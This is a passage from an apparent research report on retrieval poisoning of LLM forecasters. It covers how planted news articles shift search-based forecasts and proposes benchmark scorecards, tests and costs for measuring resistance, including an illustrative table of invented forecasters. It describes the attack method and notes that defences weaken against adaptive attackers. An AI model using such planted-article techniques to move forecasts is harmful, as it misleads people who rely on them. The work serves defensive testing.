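Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to which of two systems is harder to manipulate. Lu and Zhang's cautious version of Qwen had a much better clean Brier score than the basic version, but planted articles moved its forecasts farther.

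| Five planted articles | Basic Qwen | Cautious Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, clean | 0.250 | 0.184 |
| Net shift, pushing up | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Brier score, pushing up | 0.451 | 0.432 |
| Net shift, pushing to the opposite side | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Brier score, pushing to the opposite side | 0.346 | 0.372 |

When the attacker pushed each forecast towards the opposite side of 0.5, the system that had been clearly more accurate became the less accurate of the two.

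Lu and Zhang attribute the larger shift to the cautious version's stricter relevance filter, which made planted articles a larger share of what it read. Its lower clean forecasts could also have contributed. They averaged 0.39, so they could rise by 0.61 on average, while the basic version's could rise by 0.51. The net upward shifts are almost the same as a share of those maximum rises, at 36% and 35%.

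Starting position can't explain the results of the downward attacks, though, because the cautious version had less room to fall but still moved farther. However, downward articles reversed a smaller share of its opposed forecasts, 41% compared with 45% for the basic version after subtracting the placebo rate. Overall, the evidence that the cautious version is easier to manipulate is fairly good for average shifts but mixed for reversals.

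The same change can make a forecasting system both more accurate and more resistant to planted articles. When the basic system made a separate forecast from each article and took the median, its accuracy improved, and the average upward shift caused by five planted articles fell from 0.215 to 0.132. Turning off search made it more accurate still and kept planted articles from reaching it. But turning off search would be a poor choice for the AIA Forecaster, which forecasts far worse without it.

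Lu and Zhang's comparisons all use the same small model, so the relationship could be quite different in stronger systems. The AIA Forecaster is among the leaders on ForecastBench. A rebuilt version of it resisted forced articles better than the simple forecasters did, but its wide search found the planted article far more often.

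## Reporting resistance to manipulation in forecasting benchmarks

Ranking systems by accuracy can produce a different order from ranking them by resistance to manipulation, so a benchmark has to measure resistance separately. The main forecasting benchmarks publish metrics for accuracy, calibration and profit, but none for how much a planted article changes a forecast. Researchers already have most of what they would need to score this, including replayable news archives and a precedent for scoring forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

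### What benchmarks score now

| Benchmark | Main scores | News the forecaster reads |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty | Depends on the entrant |
| Metaculus's AI tournament | Score relative to the other bots | Depends on the entrant |
| Prophet Arena | Brier score, calibration error, market return | The same search results for every model |
| Foresight Arena | Brier score, and the same score relative to the market price | Depends on the entrant |
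| Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, accuracy, log score relative to the market price | A dated news archive |

Prophet Arena uses live questions from prediction markets. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) score each model in three ways, including calibration error and market return. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Market return is the amount a trader would get back per dollar by betting on whichever side looks cheaper given the model's forecast.

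The models' ranking depends on the measure used. Yang and colleagues highlight five models tested on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. GPT-5 had the best Brier score (0.184) and the best return of the five, though it lost six cents per dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest calibration error but the third-best Brier score. Grok-4 came second on Brier score and fourth on return.

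A single search agent collects the news for each Prophet Arena question, and all 23 models read the same results. A tester could therefore add a planted article to the stored results and run a forced test on every model without publishing anything. The test wouldn't show whether a model's own search would have found the article. The shared search is also a weakness, because if it picked up a planted article from the live web, all 23 models would read it.

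*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares each agent with the market using an Alpha Score, which is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market price is 0.60, the agent's forecast is 0.80 and the event happens, the Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the market price always scores zero. It would also look perfectly resistant to planted articles, provided that traders had not believed them.

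Agents in Foresight Arena commit their forecasts to a blockchain before the outcome, so nobody can change them afterwards. This protects the record of what an agent forecast, but not the news the agent read. The leaderboard in the paper comes from a simulation, so its figures don't describe real models.

Two comparisons suggest that benchmark designers have not treated resistance to manipulation as a standard feature. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten forecasting benchmarks on six features, such as whether agents do their own research and whether testers can replay past dates. Yang and colleagues compare five benchmarks on five features. Neither set of features includes resistance to attacks. A benchmark could still have tested attacks, as FutureX did in its five fake-site scenarios.

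Researchers who study poisoned search results in question answering more often report figures both with and without an attack, as Xiang and colleagues did for their defence. Zhang and Stadie cite a benchmark of thirteen poisoning attacks and seven defences, which showed that current defences do not generalise. A forecasting benchmark could also report both figures, but a forecast has no correct answer to be checked against until the event resolves, so the figure under attack would have to measure how far the forecast moved.

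### A score that needs no outcome

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) provide a precedent for judging forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, they ask a model several logically related questions and test whether its answers are consistent. If the model gives the Democratic and Republican candidates a 60% chance each of winning the same election, at least one answer must be wrong.

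Their main measure is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. It treats the forecasts as prices from the kind of automated market maker described earlier, with *b* = $1. For an event with forecast *p* and its opposite with forecast *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 give a profit of about $0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 give about $0.057. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.10, but the second error is worse because one forecast is close to zero, where a small difference in probability is a large difference in odds. A model fails a check only if the profit is at least $0.01, so ordinary variation between runs rarely counts as a failure.

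Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of consistency check and found that consistency correlated with accuracy for every forecaster they analysed. Some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier score, while others carried little information. They also published 3,000 checks that a tester can score today, although the underlying questions resolve in 2028.

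A forecaster can pass some of the checks without any skill. One that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules, including the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must sum to 1. It fails the rule that the chance of *P* times the chance of *Q* given *P* must equal the chance of both, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A resistance score has the same problem, since a forecaster that never changes its forecasts would pass.

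The precedent also shows a risk of optimising for the second score. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until they agree with each other. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

Consistency checks can't replace a test with planted articles. A system that has read a false report that Tether went bankrupt might put the chance of insolvency at 0.95 and the chance of survival at 0.05, and these answers would pass a consistency check because they sum to 1.

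### A possible scorecard

The following scorecard is an illustration, and no benchmark uses it. It has five parts:

- The clean Brier score.
- The net shift in a natural-retrieval test with 1, 4 and 16 planted articles, and with the same numbers of placebo articles as controls. The planted articles should cover different angles.
- The fewest articles that move the median question by 0.10. If 16 are not enough, the entry is "more than 16".
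- The response to genuine news, where 0 means that the system ignores it and 1 means that it moves as far as human forecasters do.
- The share of clean decisions that change when the system's defence is on, with the rate for a plain re-run beside it.

Neither 2026 study reports every item on the scorecard. Lu and Zhang report Brier scores and shifts in probability but test at most ten articles. Zhang and Stadie test up to sixteen and report reversals and the accuracy of the forecast's direction, but not Brier scores or shifts in probability.

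The next table shows the scorecard for two invented forecasters and a third that never searches for news. All the numbers are made up.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | No search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Brier score | 0.110 | 0.125 | 0.210 |
| Net shift, 1 article | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Net shift, 4 articles | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Net shift, 16 articles | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Fewest articles to move the median question by 0.10 | 4 | 16 | more than 16 |
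| Response to genuine news | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Clean decisions changed by a defence (re-run) | no defence | 22% (9%) | no defence |

Forecaster A searches widely and has no defence. It is more accurate than B and follows real news much more closely, but one planted article moves it four times as far as B. Four articles also move A farther, but sixteen overwhelm B's defence and move it slightly farther than A. Someone worried about a careless hoaxer would choose B. Against a determined attacker, the two differ little in resistance, so A might be preferable for its accuracy.

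One article moves A's forecasts by 0.12 on average, but the median shift is less than 0.10 because a minority of questions with large shifts raise the average. Attackers who can choose their question would look for those questions, so a benchmark might also report the shift on the most easily moved tenth of questions.

A forecaster with no search has the best possible figures for resistance but would be nearly useless for questions that depend on recent events. Only its Brier score and its response to genuine news would reveal this weakness. The Brier score alone might not be enough, because a system can forecast well on average by staying close to base rates or copying market prices and still miss the rare story that should change its answer.

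The resistance figures also need fewer questions than the comparison of accuracy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov work out how many predictions it takes to show that one forecaster is better than another source of probabilities. If the two give probabilities *p* and *b* for an event whose true chance is *q*, the difference between their squared errors has variance

4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

If *q* = 0.5 and the forecasts typically differ by 0.15, detecting a true advantage of *α* with 80% probability takes about 0.139 / *α*² predictions. That would be about 350 predictions for an advantage of 0.02, 620 for A's advantage of 0.015 over B, and 1,400 for an advantage of 0.01.

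For comparison, on Lu and Zhang's 500 questions, the average shift after five articles had a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.23. With 300 questions, the interval would widen to about 0.02 either side of the average. The difference of 0.09 between A and B after one article would be obvious even in a test too small to show which is more accurate.

### How far a forecast should move

A model can respond too strongly or too weakly to genuine news, so the scorecard needs a reference. EvolveCast, the test in Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, uses human forecasters as the reference. It compares how far a model's forecast moves after the model reads a news item with how far the Metaculus community's forecast moved.

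Yuan and colleagues collected 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, covering 203 yes/no questions with at least 100 human forecasts each. For each substantial comment on a question, they searched for articles from the previous week and kept the one most similar to the comment. The model forecasts once with only the question and once with the news item added. The researchers then check whether its forecast moved in the same direction as the community's and by a similar amount.

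They compare the model's forecasts with people's forecasts instead of the outcome because scoring against the outcome rewards unjustified certainty. If the available news makes an event 60% likely, 0.60 is the right forecast even if the event then happens, and a model that forecast 1.00 would only have been lucky.

The models tested were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly changed their forecasts too little. The best model matched the community's direction (up, down or unchanged) 35% of the time. When asked only for the direction and not for a probability, the best model reached 49%. The news items therefore contained usable information, but the models had trouble turning it into probabilities.

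For the scorecard, a tester could turn the comparison into one ratio:

response = total movement in the community's direction / total movement by the community.

Suppose people's forecast moves from 0.55 to 0.70 after an article, and a system's moves from 0.55 to 0.60. The system's response on that question is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33. The response is negative if the system moves in the opposite direction from people. A value above 1 means the system reacts more strongly than people do, so the best score is the one closest to 1, not the highest.

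EvolveCast's human figures would need changes before a benchmark could use them this way. The community's movement runs from the date of the question to the date of the news item, so it reflects everything people learned in between. The model usually sees only the latest item, which could make it look too cautious. But giving the models all the earlier items as well didn't help, and the best model's agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32%.

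Yuan and colleagues also rescale the community's probability *P* before comparing it with the model's, using

*h* = σ(ln(*P* / 0.5) / ln 2),

where σ is the logistic function. A rise from 0.55 to 0.70 becomes a rise from about 0.53 to 0.62. A model that moved by exactly as much as people did would then appear to have overreacted. A scorecard should compare the original probabilities.

Small models barely reacted to news in EvolveCast, while in Lu and Zhang's results one planted article moved a small model's forecast by 0.13 on average. However, an attacker writes an article to settle the question, which ordinary news seldom does, and EvolveCast's models saw only a title and headline. The two results could both hold if small models underreact to routine news and follow dramatic claims. A benchmark would therefore need genuine articles that make dramatic claims as well as routine ones.

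No human forecasts based on the planted articles exist for comparison, since nobody outside the test has read them. Testers could collect some by showing the articles to a small panel of forecasters in private and explaining afterwards that the events were invented. The panel's forecasts would probably move too, and reasonably so. Suppose the chance of Tether's insolvency is 0.95 if a report of its bankruptcy is true and 0.15 if it is false. A reader who thinks half of such reports are true should forecast 0.55. The system's forecast of 0.95 is right only for a reader who is certain the report is true, but a reader who cannot check it should not stay at 0.15 either.

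### Separate columns or one combined score

Most people who consult a leaderboard look at little besides the ranking. If the ranking depends only on accuracy, developers have little reason to improve their scores in the other columns. A combined score would give them a reason, and buyers would not have to weigh seven numbers against each other.

The obvious way to combine them is to estimate the Brier score a system would have if attackers targeted some of its questions. When the clean forecasts are right on average and every attacked forecast moves by *s*, the estimate is

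clean Brier score + share of questions attacked × *s*².

If attackers plant four articles on each question they target, A scores 0.110 + 0.036 × share and B scores 0.125 + 0.008 × share, where share is the fraction of questions targeted. A ranks first unless that fraction exceeds about 54%. With one or sixteen articles per targeted question, A ranks first even if attackers target every question. Ranking by this score would therefore nearly always put A first, although four articles move its forecasts more than twice as far as B's.

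The calculation is correct, but few users need its result. A fund that trades thousands of small markets may care about its average error. An adviser who needs one reliable election forecast cares about the chance that someone attacks that question, which could be close to 100%, so no single share of attacked questions suits both users.

Paleka and colleagues could add up the results of ten consistency checks because they expressed each one as money lost to the same kind of bet. Accuracy and resistance have no common unit until someone decides how often attacks happen, how many articles they involve and how much it matters to miss a real story. Those decisions would determine the ranking, but a combined score would not show them to readers.

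A benchmark could instead rank systems by clean Brier score and admit only those that meet minimum standards. If it required a net shift of at most 0.15 with four articles and a response to genuine news of at least 0.50, neither A nor B would qualify. Lowering the required response to 0.40 would admit B but not A, so the choice of limits could matter more than any difference in accuracy.

Separate columns are better for a published table, with rows sorted by Brier score as usual. The benchmark's website could calculate a single number for users who want one, using an attack rate they enter. Developers may still ignore every column but the first. A benchmark could make this less likely by printing the four-article shift next to the Brier score on the main leaderboard instead of on a separate page.

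### When the benchmark is live

ForecastBench, Metaculus and Prophet Arena use questions about events that have not happened yet, and the systems they test read the current web. Their organisers can't plant false stories on the web, for the reasons given earlier. But they could plant them in a frozen archive and test systems on past questions, because measuring how far a planted story shifts a forecast requires neither a live question nor a known outcome. They could run this test a few times a year and publish the result beside the live Brier score.

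The tester can also insert the article between the search engine and the model, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did with comments on web pages. The system under test then reads the article alongside the day's real news, and no one else sees it. But the tester has to decide which queries return the article and how high it ranks, and so assumes the exposure rate instead of measuring it.

Both options require access to the system's search tool. In Foresight Arena, agents run on their owners' computers and submit only their probabilities and, if they choose, their reasoning. The organisers of such a benchmark could measure resistance only if entrants supplied a version of their system with a replaceable search tool. Companies might refuse, but if the organisers left those entries blank in the resistance column, readers would at least know that nobody had tested the systems.

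Commercial search engines are another obstacle, because their contents and rankings change daily and a tester can't restore last month's version. Replaying saved results from the clean run doesn't solve this, because an agent that reads about an invented fine will probably search for more about it, and the saved results contain nothing for that query.

A frozen archive like the ones Zhang and Stadie used avoids the problem, but the result then applies to a system's design rather than the product customers use. The scorecard should include the archive's name, just as a fuel-economy figure is reported with the name of the driving test.

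### Forecast-Dojo as a test archive

Forecast-Dojo already provides much of what such a test needs. Ye and colleagues combine 18.8 million dated news articles with 1,568 past events from Polymarket and reserve 230 of the events for evaluation. An agent can search the archive, read full articles and run calculations, but it can access only articles dated on or before the forecast date.

Each event has between three and ten forecast dates, roughly the square root of the number of days available, so an event with 49 days has seven. Every model gets the same dates. In a comparison of 12 models, access to the research tools improved the Brier score of all 12, which suggests that the archive contains useful news. The best model still scored worse than the market, at 0.546 against 0.498. These scores are the sum of the errors on every possible answer, so for a yes/no question they are twice the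 Brier scores used elsewhere.

The repeated dates would let a tester measure how long an attack's effect lasts. The tester could add a planted article before the second date and follow the shift in the forecast through the later dates as real news accumulates, which neither 2026 study did.

Ye and colleagues also let agents carry a notebook of beliefs and evidence from one date to the next. A false claim in the notebook could keep affecting forecasts after the planted article had dropped out of the search results. Comparing attacks with and without the notebook would show whether it makes the effect last longer.

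The archive would need some changes, and a few of its features would bias the results:

- The event selection favours heavily traded questions with plenty of news. Lu and Zhang's results suggest that questions with little coverage are easier to attack, so the test would probably make systems look more resistant than they are.
- The builders removed duplicate titles and nearly identical articles. If planted articles skip this step, near-copies will have an advantage that they would not have had in the original collection.
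- Article dates come mainly from what publishers declare, and the crawl date is only a fallback. Lu and Zhang's crawl-date rule is safer.
- Only 40 of the 230 evaluation events are yes/no questions. For the others, the attacker would have to choose one answer, and the tester would measure the shift in its probability.
- When a model gives no usable forecast, the scoring assigns equal probability to every answer. One model failed in 19% of its runs with research tools. In an attack test, a failed run could look like a large shift towards the middle, so the tester should count failures separately.

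The evaluation events all ended before June 2026 and the data are public, so later models may have been trained on the outcomes, and the archive would need new events regularly. Even so, adapting Forecast-Dojo looks much easier than building a new test, and its archive is thousands of times larger than the ones Zhang and Stadie used.

### Keeping the test articles useful

If a benchmark publishes its planted articles, developers can train their systems to recognise them, perhaps unintentionally, since public test data often ends up in training data. A system's forecasts might then be unaffected by the benchmark's articles but still shift in response to planted articles from other sources, the same problem that arose with the consistency checks.

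The remedy is to write new articles for each round and keep them private until the round ends. Each round needs new questions anyway. A benchmark could also change the language model that writes the articles, so that a system can't score well by learning one model's style.

The score also depends on the attacker, which is a harder problem. Zhang and Stadie found that articles which stated their conclusion outright changed decisions 7.3 percentage points more often than articles which only reported the event. Storing each article whole instead of in sections made no clear difference (−2.4 points, with an interval of −7.3 to 2.4). The wording of the articles can therefore change the score by more than the difference between some systems.

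The score is still useful for comparing systems, because every system in a round faces the same articles. The absolute numbers are less reliable, since they only reflect what one attacker achieved. The benchmark report should state who wrote the articles, what rules they followed and whether they knew about the system's defence. A defended system also needs a second test with articles adapted to its defence, because the defences described earlier looked far stronger against attackers who did not know about them.

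A different attacker could even change the ranking of the systems, just as A and B swapped places between four and sixteen articles. Running two or three kinds of attack and reporting each system's worst result would give a fairer picture than relying on one.

### What a test would cost

Zhang and Stadie report that one forecast cost $0.26 with the rebuilt AIA system and $0.003 with a forecaster that searches once. They spent about $1,750 in total on model use, with $1,150 going to the stock questions and $600 to the prediction-market questions.

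The scorecard would take about ten runs per question:

- two clean runs, to measure the noise floor
- three runs with 1, 4 and 16 planted articles
- three runs with the same numbers of placebo articles
- one run with a genuine article
- one clean run with the defence switched off, if there is one

For 300 questions, that is 3,000 forecasts. The table also includes the price Ye and colleagues report for GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model, working in Forecast-Dojo.

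| System | Cost per forecast | Cost of 3,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster that searches once | $0.003 | $9 |
| Rebuilt AIA system | $0.26 | $780 |
| GPT-5.5 agent with a notebook | $3.90 | $11,700 |
| GPT-5.5 agent without a notebook | $5.85 | $17,550 |

Running everything three times to reduce noise would triple these costs, to $2,340 for the AIA system. The total would still be trivial for cheap models. For the most expensive ones, a tester could save money by skipping the 16-article runs if four articles already move the forecast a long way.

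Writing and checking the articles could cost more than running the forecasts. Sixteen planted and sixteen placebo articles for each of 300 questions come to 9,600 articles. If a person spends five minutes on each, checking them takes 800 hours, or $24,000 at $30 an hour. At the approval rate in Zhang and Stadie's study, the testers would need to produce about 11,700 drafts to get 9,600 approved articles.

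A cheaper method would have a person check one planted and one placebo article per question, and use software to confirm that the other versions keep the same facts. That would take about 50 hours and cost $1,500. All the articles for a question would then describe the same event, so the test would miss attackers who invent several events. Every system in the round can be tested on the same articles, so with 20 entrants the checking would cost $75 per entrant, compared with $1,200 per entrant if a person read every article.
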